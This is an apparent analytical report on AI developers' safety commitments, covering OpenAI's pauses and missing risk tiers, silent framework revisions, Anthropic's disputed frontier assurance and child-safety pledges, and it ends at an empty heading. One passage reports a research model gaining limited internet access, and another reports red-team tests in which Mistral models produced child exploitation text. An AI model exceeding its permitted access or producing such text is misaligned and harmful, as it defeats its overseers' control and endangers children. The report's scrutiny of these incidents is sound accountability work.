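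OpenAI's best defence for August is that it set a standard the same day by publishing the list of stricter controls, then paused everything that fell short. On this view, work that already met the controls never had to stop. The pledge was meant to avoid developing a dangerous model without protection, and this approach would serve that purpose reasonably well.

The August list did not set out how strong each control had to be. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, so at least some of the work was unfinished. It was also still planning a framework revision that it had expected to finish before reaching Critical. OpenAI had not promised to finish the revision by then, but without it, the company had no published Critical standard when it needed one. OpenAI had promised to halt development but halted only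 part of Astra's, which is a shortfall.

If the duty to halt began only with the designation on 1 September, there is little ground for criticising OpenAI, because by then it had said what it thought the safeguards had to achieve and that Astra's achieved it. But OpenAI chooses the designation date, so under this reading a company could finish its safeguards before announcing that it had reached the threshold, and never have to halt.

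In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the August finding within a day and delayed its largest training run at some cost. It could have kept quiet about Astra until launch, and few people outside the company would have known.

### The autumn pause

OpenAI paused work again soon after Astra's release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

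This pause was closer to the halt in the 2025 framework than anything OpenAI had announced in August, because it covered both training and evaluation. But OpenAI paused in response to an incident rather than a threshold, and after the model was on the market, so the pause cannot make up for an incomplete halt in August.

During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as something to work towards, and admitted that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

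The November account has more definite rules. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and requires a review both before staff can use a research model and before its release. These rules are much closer to a checkable standard than the single line about Critical models in the 2025 framework. However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the order. Under the system OpenAI described in August, staff had up to 30 minutes after an alert to decide whether it was a false alarm.

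OpenAI has also proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by ai-today.org, the proposal does not specify exactly where the first threshold would be or how a developer would qualify to cross it. The dispute over Astra concerned the same two points.

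### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements, including those of SB 53. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the framework requires OpenAI to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI must assign the model a tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier has its own safeguards.

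In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had never assigned the tiers and had therefore violated SB 53. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September include no tiers.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI had rated these models under the Preparedness Framework. The two documents overlap, and in the newer one OpenAI says that they "together describe" its practices.

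That reply works best for cyberattacks, where a reader who knows that Astra is rated Critical loses little by not knowing its tier. It works less well for manipulation and loss of control, because neither had an equivalent rating that could replace the missing tier. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and the framework does not rate loss of control, although OpenAI lists several related abilities for further research. OpenAI published tests of whether Astra would stay within its authorised limits, but they do not show which tier the model belongs in or which safeguards that tier requires.

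OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally and left them out of the system cards. In that case the charge would be poor reporting, and its seriousness would depend on whether the document requires OpenAI to publish the tiers. If OpenAI assigned none, it broke its promise for three releases in a row. OpenAI did not claim in its reported reply that the tiers exist, which makes a breach the more likely explanation.

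## Commitments removed or rewritten without notice

xAI's 50% limit on lying lasted about ten months. In June 2026 the company replaced the number with a statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security". It published no account of the revision, as Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision*. Someone who reads only the current framework would not know that the limit had ever existed.

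A company that openly drops a rule has to defend the decision while people still remember the rule. If it drops the rule without notice, critics may think the promise still holds, and an auditor working from the current text will treat the weaker version as the baseline.

### How outsiders find an edit

Finding an unannounced edit requires a copy of the old text. The Internet Archive saves dated copies of web pages and documents, and software can compare two copies and mark every word that differs. Some groups do this routinely. The Midas Project's Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' safety policies, and Open Terms Archive publishes dated notes on changes to those companies' terms of service and privacy policies.

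A file hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents, is a quicker check. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, so comparing hashes can show that a company has replaced a document even if it kept the same title and version number.

Zhu found nine such replacements among the safety frameworks. Most were trivial, such as Google DeepMind correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname and OpenAI changing some punctuation. But by late March 2025, Meta had narrowed the scope of its framework by deleting a few words, while keeping the label "version 1.1". The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, and now covered only those that exceed them.

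### Zhu's study of silent revisions

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks, and Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions of them all. Only seven of the developers had more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven and traced 710 commitments across them.

A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post, and put it in one of three groups:

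- *Announced:* a reader of the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- *Partially announced:* the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not how it changed.
- *Silent:* the account does not identify the change at all.

The silent revision rate has a strict form, which treats a partial announcement as silence, and a lenient form, which does not:

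Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and did not identify the other 10. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 57% (24 of 42) on the strict count, which includes the partially announced changes, and 24% (10 of 42) on the lenient count, which excludes them.

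Google DeepMind only partly announced its September 2025 revisions. One of its thresholds had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which alerted readers to changes but gave them little reason to expect that a number had been removed.

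Developers published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 64% were silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so these figures exclude the 88 material changes in them.

Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to slightly less than half if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes.

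Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were thus about as likely to omit a weakening altogether as a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. The comparison includes only 54 strengthenings, two of them OpenAI's.

The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu, who designed the study and wrote the coding rules, then settled the disputed cases alone. No other person coded the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

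Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and agreement on this question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. But their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that companies fail to clearly identify about half or more of their material changes. The lenient rate is less certain.

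None of this shows that companies meant to hide anything. People who write change logs tend to record the changes they planned and may overlook smaller commitments that changed along the way.

The most reliable remedy in the study was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu checked the one for version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. In its written summaries of the same revision, Anthropic omitted one of these changes and described another without stating its direction. Anthropic says on its version history page that it will log all further changes there and in the policy's change log.

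### OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) promised to run its risk tests on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", meaning versions with extra training for that misuse.

OpenAI's revised framework of 15 April 2025 no longer requires such tests for most models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that it now planned to run them only on models whose weights it would release. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote (Fortune, 2025), though he added that he was glad to see the framework updated.

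The change makes some sense, because outsiders can fine-tune a model freely once they have its weights. But a thief could do the same with stolen weights, and fine-tuning also helps testers find abilities that ordinary tests miss.

When OpenAI announced its updated Preparedness Framework, it highlighted "stronger requirements" for safeguards. The change log listed twelve items, including that OpenAI might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The log omitted a new footnote under which fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. It also omitted the removal of a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

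OpenAI's earlier argument that no standard required tests of fine-tuned models is a reason for dropping its promise, but doesn't explain why the log was incomplete. The footnote and the removal of the promise of access are both unannounced changes. The new text also doesn't excuse OpenAI for any tests it skipped before 15 April, while the old text still applied.

### Anthropic's security standard before Claude Opus 4

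On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop thieves from taking a model's weights. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model to need that standard. Anthropic had previously promised controls against most insiders, excluding only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders in general and covered only staff without access to the systems that process the weights.

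Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, noticed the edit and accused Anthropic of quietly lowering its standard just before having to meet it. The Midas Project's *How Anthropic’s AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* also criticised last-minute changes that weakened the policy.

Anthropic made this revision openly, with a new version number and a redline, and made it before the duty took effect. The objection to its timing is still serious. Staff who can access the weights are the insiders best placed to steal them, and a company that rewrites a standard a week before it applies has probably discovered that it would otherwise miss it, a reason that a redline doesn't show.

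### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

In March 2025 the Midas Project reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from the web page where it tracked its voluntary promises. The removed commitments included sharing information about AI risks and researching bias and discrimination. Anthropic (2024) had listed them on a version of the page dated 19 November 2024. A separate set of White House commitments on sexual abuse imagery remained on the page.

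Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that the removal "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was "working on a fix", according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). He said Anthropic still followed the commitments.

The evidence favours Clark's account over a political motive, though suspicion was natural because the deletion came soon after Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. By late August Anthropic was listing the commitments again, and the July 2026 version of its page links to archived copies for every half-year since January 2025. In any case, Anthropic had made these promises to the White House, which had published them itself, so removing them from a web page without notice could not have cancelled them.

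### Military use and weapons

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and removed the explicit ban on using its models for "military and warfare". The old policy had also barred "weapons development", and the new one still prohibited developing or using weapons. OpenAI said the rewrite made the policy clearer and more specific to each service.

The Intercept reported the missing words two days later. OpenAI replied that it had wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It later added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This second answer suggests that the deletion changed policy as well as style. OpenAI's description of the revision did not disclose that it had removed a ban on military use.

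Google dropped a similar promise much more publicly. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025, it replaced them with principles that contain no such list and instead promise human oversight and respect for international law. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis and senior Google executive James Manyika cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

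Google announced its decision and gave reasons, so the many people who objected could do so at once. But the post did not list what Google had deleted, and journalists had to compare the two versions to show that the weapons pledge was gone.

### Revisions in 2026

Several companies rewrote their frameworks in 2026. Zhu's comparisons include the following changes.

| Developer | Old text | New text | Company's account |
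|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Keep a list of further capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Deleted | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, February | Consider a full reassessment when a model improves by a set amount, or after six months of improvements | Publish risk reports every three to six months | Gave the new schedule but did not mention the old trigger |
| Microsoft, February | Discuss improving the framework "every six months" | "At least every twelve months" | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
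| Meta, April | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Quoted both phrases in its change log |

Meta weakened its promise more than Microsoft did but was more open about it. Microsoft noted in its log that the schedule had changed, but not that the interval had doubled.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in its February revision, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company explained that decision at length, and its account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words. But 27 of the 86 material changes were silent under the lenient standard, and 58 under the strict one. Anthropic did not publish a redline for the revision, which was its largest.

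### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

By then Anthropic had also published its Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control over it. It also covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

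Anthropic said when announcing the new framework that it would be the company's compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went further than the law.

Critics object that, as a result, the law does not cover Anthropic's most detailed promises, which tied specific abilities to specific safeguards. Gallagher considers the compliance framework thin and argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with it, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

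Anthropic's statements about SB 53 had also given people reason to expect otherwise. When it endorsed the law, Anthropic said it would "formalize practices" the company already followed, and named the Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. In December it added that the law would prevent companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly". That protection covers the compliance framework, but Anthropic had kept its pause pledge in the voluntary policy. It dropped the pledge two months after the December statement.

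There is a reasonable case for having a voluntary policy alongside the legal document. Companies would probably make fewer ambitious promises if each one carried a legal penalty, and a voluntary policy lets them go further than they are willing to guarantee. But this argument works only if the legal document has enough substance of its own.

Version 3.0 of the scaling policy no longer contains Anthropic's detailed plans for security audits, which had included sample checks of its controls and tests by renowned outside experts. The compliance framework, a legal document, covers the subject in weaker, more general terms, saying that the company's controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not connect this wording to the missing plans.

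The compliance framework has its own change log, and Anthropic promises in it to explain any material update within thirty days. By late July 2026 the document had reached its fourth version. According to the log, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories in March, which by then included harmful manipulation, and revised the threshold for automated AI research again in June and July. When Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on Anthropic's portal. Readers could see that the company had changed its thresholds but could not check whether the new ones were stricter or looser.

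## Anthropic's disputed assurance about not advancing the frontier

Several people say that Anthropic gave an assurance in its early years that it would not advance the frontier, the level of ability that the best AI models have reached. Unlike a published policy that was later edited, this assurance can't be checked against an archived copy. In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than rival models. Some supporters concluded that the company had broken its word, while one of its researchers said it had never made such a commitment.

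### What Anthropic published

The closest thing to a written assurance is Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety*, dated 8 March 2023. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it, and begun deploying Claude only once the gap between the model and "the public state of the art" had narrowed.

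The essay describes one decision and does not say that Anthropic will release future models once other companies have nearly caught up, though a reader could infer such a rule. On future conduct, the same passage says only that the company aims "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities".

The essay also argues against falling behind. Anthropic thought that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in models near human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models are very dangerous, researchers would need them to prove it. This is a good argument for building leading models, but it doesn't show that a company has to sell them, since Anthropic itself had studied Claude for months before releasing it.

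Anthropic said in the essay that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" about the kind of safety standards it later put in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It announced no similar plan for a limit on advancing the frontier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went a little further in a Future of Life Institute podcast that same March. He said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models "way bigger" than those of other organisations, and that Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In another 2023 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration in AI, but that once it had happened, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". These are opinions about how to behave, and the second suggests that Anthropic's behaviour had already changed.

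### What people say they heard in private

The private assurances sound firmer. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that model, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. His own post about the conversation is no longer online, but other people's copies preserve the wording.

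The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a fuller account in *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers write. Gwern had talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but "would only release access to second-best models". By this account, Anthropic would wait for another company to move first, then catch up.

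Moskovitz and Gwern are the best witnesses because both had spoken to Amodei, but both described an impression without quoting him. Gwern was also writing 17 months after the conversation and had seen Moskovitz's account, which may have influenced the recollection.

The evidence from staff is mixed. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a 2023 discussion of the essay, the LessWrong writer Ray Arnold reported that an unnamed employee had said "something like" Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research stayed relevant, but "not at the actual front". Arnold wrote this about a year before the dispute, so the dispute cannot have influenced his account, but the account is a paraphrase. A critic of Anthropic later printed it as the employee's own words, then removed it after a reader pointed out the mistake.

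By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, recalled that he had tried to understand the company's strategy before taking the job and never got the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, another LessWrong discussion, he said that staff used to talk about thinking carefully before releases, but that these were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy". Another participant replied that a different employee remembered the idea being widespread in 2022. Hubinger, who had seen that employee's words privately, disputed this description.

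| Evidence | Form | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 essay | Written by the company | It held a model back in 2022; no promise about later releases |
| Amodei's 2023 interviews | Recorded first-hand statements | He opposed racing ahead but wanted to stay near or on the frontier |
| Moskovitz | First-hand testimony, original post gone | A commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch |
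| Gwern | First-hand testimony, 17 months later | A policy of releasing only second-best models |
| Arnold's account of an employee | Hearsay, recorded before the dispute | An aim of staying just behind the leaders |
| Hubinger | First-hand testimony from a former job candidate, now on the staff | General thoughts about strategy, no commitment |

Participants in the Claude 3 discussion quoted a leaked investor pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". One participant thought that if Amodei had told investors this while promising Moskovitz never to take a meaningful lead, he must have lied to one of them. Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company could train the best model and keep it private unless a newcomer became a threat. That is possible, but it would be a strange plan to offer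 investors putting in billions of dollars.

### The launch of Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic launched the Claude 3 family on 4 March 2024. It said Opus, the largest of the three models, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks" and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Slashdot's *Anthropic Releases New Version of Claude That Beats GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra* carried a news report that called it, at least on paper, a "new high watermark" for commercial chatbots.

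Opus's benchmark results were less impressive than Anthropic's advertising suggested. Anthropic had mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark for which the LessWrong post had scores for both. It also scored higher, 31.0 to 27.3, on 267 word puzzles that one participant ran. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo model. The main exception may have been GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, on which Opus did very well and GPT-4 Turbo had no published score.

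Benchmarks can miss things that users notice. One participant had judged from the scores that Opus did not "substantially advance" the frontier, but after using it for a day thought it was advancing the frontier "at least a little", especially in coding and mathematics.

Critics argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Opus was better than its rivals. Either the advertising was wrong, or Anthropic had advanced the frontier, which its supporters thought it would avoid doing. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the advertising mattered in itself, because nobody can enforce a promise if the company's public claims don't count as evidence. He has a point, since rivals and investors also respond to a claim of leadership before anyone has verified it.

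Whether the launch did any harm is a separate question. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that a strong competitor makes investors less sure who will win, so OpenAI attracts less money than it would with a monopoly. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* considers the risk that a company with a smaller lead will spend less on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, but also suggests that competition from Anthropic had improved OpenAI's safety research and commitments. In a poll of forum users, most did not think the release had increased the risk from AI. One critic accepted this result but still thought the release was wrong, because a company can break a promise without doing any damage.

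### Four readings of the record

Habryka thinks Anthropic made a promise and broke it. He wrote that the company had made an "explicit commitment" to many people, including Moskovitz. The campaign group ControlAI also treats the matter as settled. Its *Artificial Guarantees* lists Anthropic's statement that it "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities" beside the company's claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months after Opus, "raises the industry bar for intelligence".

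ControlAI's wording is much stricter than anything Moskovitz or Gwern reported. It leaves out "meaningfully" and "with a launch", and would rule out even private research on better models. If Anthropic made an open-ended promise not to lead, it has broken that promise several times, regardless of how good Opus was. It later advertised a series of models as advances, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

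A second possibility is that Anthropic did intend not to advance the frontier, but changed its mind. One participant in the Claude 3 discussion placed the change in late 2022 or early 2023, around ChatGPT's release, which fits Amodei's remark to Patel. Employees later told Arnold that Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment, though holding back might have been something they were "generally trying to do" in earlier years. Hubinger described the newer strategy as writing safety commitments into the Responsible Scaling Policy and releasing models only "within the confines" of it.

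On this account, the releases of 2025 and 2026 are unsurprising. But the policy did not make clear that it was replacing an older restraint, and some supporters had assumed that Anthropic would both follow the policy and stay behind the frontier.

The assurance may instead have been only that Anthropic would not speed up the race between AI companies. If "meaningfully advance" meant making a leap that forces other companies to hurry, Opus was probably acceptable, because it was roughly level with models already on sale. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, had spoken in these terms when he said that the company wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)".

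Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 gives this reading some support. Anthropic gave the model to launch partners for defensive security work, then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This looks a little like its restraint with the first Claude. However, the programme was meant to protect software, and announcing a powerful model can spur rivals even if few people can use it. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic's rivals would have moved without it, so nobody can tell whether it has sped up the race. Outsiders would therefore find it almost impossible to prove that Anthropic had broken a promise with this meaning.

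Hubinger says there was never a commitment, only "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". If he is right, the later releases broke no commitment. His account explains the rumours well, since the claim grew stricter as people repeated it. It is less convincing for Moskovitz and Gwern, who heard from Amodei directly. One of them could easily have misunderstood him, but both came away with much the same idea, so something he said probably encouraged it.

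A company should correct even an honest misunderstanding once it knows about it. A participant in the discussion with Hubinger distinguished between staff who spread a false impression, staff who noticed it but did not correct it, and staff who were unaware of it. Anthropic could hardly have been unaware after March 2024, because its employees were taking part in the argument. Yet according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic had still not clarified its position when it released the model of that name.

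### Applying the five-step test

Anthropic did not breach its 2023 essay by launching Opus, because the essay contained no promise about later releases. The private assurance is much harder to judge. Amodei seems to have given it to individuals, so it is unclear whether the public was promised anything. It is also uncertain how firm the wording was. *Anthropic AI made the right call* tallies the evidence and notes that "nobody has quotes" for what senior staff told people working on AI safety. A launch would have triggered the duty, but no one recorded how large an advance was too large or how long the restraint would last.

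Anthropic released models that it described as leading the field, without giving advance notice that it had changed its approach. On the day it launched Claude 3, it said publicly that "being at the frontier of AI development" was the best way to steer the technology towards good outcomes. It did not mention that some supporters had understood that it would not advance the frontier.

The promise therefore cannot be checked. Most likely, Anthropic intended to hold back, Amodei described this to some people in terms they took as binding, and the company dropped the idea without telling them. If Moskovitz's account is accurate and the commitment was still in force, Anthropic had breached it by the time it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least according to its own description of that model.

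The assurance is not reliable now, because Anthropic's July 2026 account of its voluntary commitments does not make a release depend on what competitors have already released.

### The trouble with unwritten promises

Because nobody wrote the assurance down, people held Anthropic to different promises. Moskovitz's version allows a small advance, while Gwern's allows none because it limits Anthropic to a second-best model. Anthropic could therefore have broken Gwern's version by releasing Opus while still keeping Moskovitz's.

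People also acted on the assurance they thought Anthropic had given. One participant in the Claude 3 discussion, who had been sharing ideas with Anthropic, said they would probably stop for a while. Another, who thought Amodei's public statements were compatible with the launch, agreed that the company had benefited from its reputation for holding back. Investors and job candidates may have relied on that reputation too, though it is hard to tell how many would have chosen differently without it.

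Anyone who receives an assurance like this can send the speaker a written account of it and ask whether it is accurate. A reply would settle the wording, and a refusal to confirm it would be useful to know about before investing or taking a job. Anthropic could have clarified its position for everyone by publishing what it had told its supporters and whether it still applied. It would have faced criticism for changing course, but supporters would not have had to piece together its position from a deleted post and other people's memories.

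## Child safety pledges and later lapses

On 23 April 2024, ten companies agreed to a written set of child safety principles for AI called Safety by Design. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The pledge was organised by two non-profits, Thorn, which builds technology to detect child sexual abuse online, and All Tech Is Human, which Polgar founded. Invoke, a maker of image-generation software, joined in July. xAI is not among the signatories.

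### The duties at each stage

The principles define abuse material as images and videos of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. Exploitation material is a wider category that also includes text, such as grooming messages. Some of the duties cover only images and videos, so they don't apply to text written by chatbots.

Thorn (2024) groups the duties by the stage of a model's life:

- *Develop.* Companies keep both kinds of material out of their training data and report any abuse material they find. They also address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content, because a model can combine the two. They test their models throughout development for the ability to produce such material, and build provenance tools that hold up against people trying to defeat them.
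- *Deploy.* Companies combat abusive content in their products, let users report it, and assess their own models before hosting them. Those that host other people's models do so in a way that minimises the number able to generate abuse imagery.
- *Maintain.* Companies remove tools built for abuse from their platforms and search results, including "nudify" services, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. They also keep their protections up to date as misuse changes.

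The companies could sign up to the principles alone or also to a list of specific measures. Mistral did both. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* says the company will "work towards implementing" the principles, but it introduces the measures with the firmer "We will". These include testing models for abuse and exploitation material, detecting such material in inputs and outputs, and adding a child safety section to model cards.

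The principles acknowledge that the law limits testing. Meta points out that US federal law forbids anyone from creating abuse imagery, even to test a safety system, so a company can't test its image model by asking for such imagery and counting the failures.

### The White House pledges of September 2024

On 12 September 2024 the White House (2024) announced further voluntary commitments, which also covered intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly and safeguard it from image-based sexual abuse, to stress-test their models against producing such images, and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Common Crawl, which supplies web data for training, made only the first of these promises.

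Under the third promise, each company decides when removal is appropriate, so outsiders would struggle to prove a breach. None of the three promises includes a deadline or a duty to report.

Google and Meta appear elsewhere in the announcement, but for steps they were already taking, such as Google's changes to its search engine and Meta's removal of accounts involved in sexual extortion. Neither company made the promises on training data and testing, and neither did Mistral or xAI.

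### Who reported, and who checked

The Safety by Design signatories had also agreed to publish their progress. According to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024), the organisers recommended a report every three months, but only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed. These are three of the smallest signatories. The other eight, including all the leading model developers, chose to report once a year.

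The quarterly reports came out in July 2024, October 2024 and January 2025. In October, Civitai and Metaphysic reported no progress since July, citing other work. Thorn then moved everyone to an annual schedule, which it says applies to companies "who choose to participate" (Thorn, 2025).

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first annual report, came out on 21 October 2025, eighteen months after the pledge. It covers the year to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, link to their own report, or do both. Those that answered the survey could also let Thorn compare the actions they reported with their promises.

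| Companies | What they supplied | Published comparison with their promises |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | A link to their own report | None |
| Anthropic, Google | Their own report and survey answers | None |
| Meta, OpenAI | Survey answers | None |
| Mistral | Survey answers | For most principles |
| Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic | Survey answers, after earlier quarterly reports | For every principle |

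All eleven companies supplied answers, and they kept the promise to report more widely than any other. But Thorn did not audit or independently confirm any of the answers, and some gave very little detail. OpenAI said only that it works closely with its product team when answering on the principle that includes publishing a child safety section for each model.

Mistral reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for abuse and exploitation material, but this figure can mislead. Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that it refers to a filter for sexual content in general, which can miss signs specific to child abuse, and that exploitation material may contain no nudity.

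Thorn is also not a fully independent reviewer, since it supplies detection tools to some of the companies, including OpenAI. It has acknowledged the weakness of self-reporting. Its summary of the first year, *Safety by Design* (2025), argued that independent evaluators find problems that internal teams miss. Thorn has since produced a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, and it says technical standards of this kind can make third-party audits possible. In August 2026 its progress page still listed only one annual report.

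### Mistral's image-reading models

In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that, in its tests, Mistral's Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b were 60 times more likely to produce written child exploitation material than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both Mistral models accept images and text and reply in text.

Davies (2025), in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, reported responses from both models that were plainly of the kind Mistral had promised to guard against. The pledge covers grooming text, so it applies even though the models could not generate images. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures and so benefits from alarming results, and a ratio like "60 times" can look enormous when the better models almost never fail.

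Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. It called testing for this weakness essential and said, "we are partnering with Thorn on the topic". Thorn told Davies that it was not working with Mistral on any such testing at the time, though the two were in discussions.

The outside tests do not prove that Mistral skipped its own. Mistral said in the annual report that it ran automated evaluations for exploitation material and had assessed every newly hosted model, and Portnoff and Simpson recorded no gap on that principle. If Mistral did run the evaluations, either they missed a weakness that an outside company could find, or they found it and Mistral released the models anyway.

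Other failures are easier to establish because they come from Mistral's own answers. By the end of the reporting period it had not:

- put in place detection of exploitation material in the outputs of its cloud service
- added a child safety section to its model cards
- gone back to assess older models that it had never tested.

Mistral had promised all three in the part of its pledge that begins "We will". These are shortfalls even though the pledge gave no date, because Mistral kept releasing models and a promise about model cards applies whenever a company publishes one. Mistral said the model card section was missing because it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act. That might justify a particular format, but its pledge did not make the promise conditional on a law. Mistral named further testing as a priority for 2025.

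Mistral gets its image generation from Black Forest Labs, which had not signed the principles, and Mistral had not confirmed what protections that company used. A signatory can thus offer a product whose riskiest part comes from a company that has not signed.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

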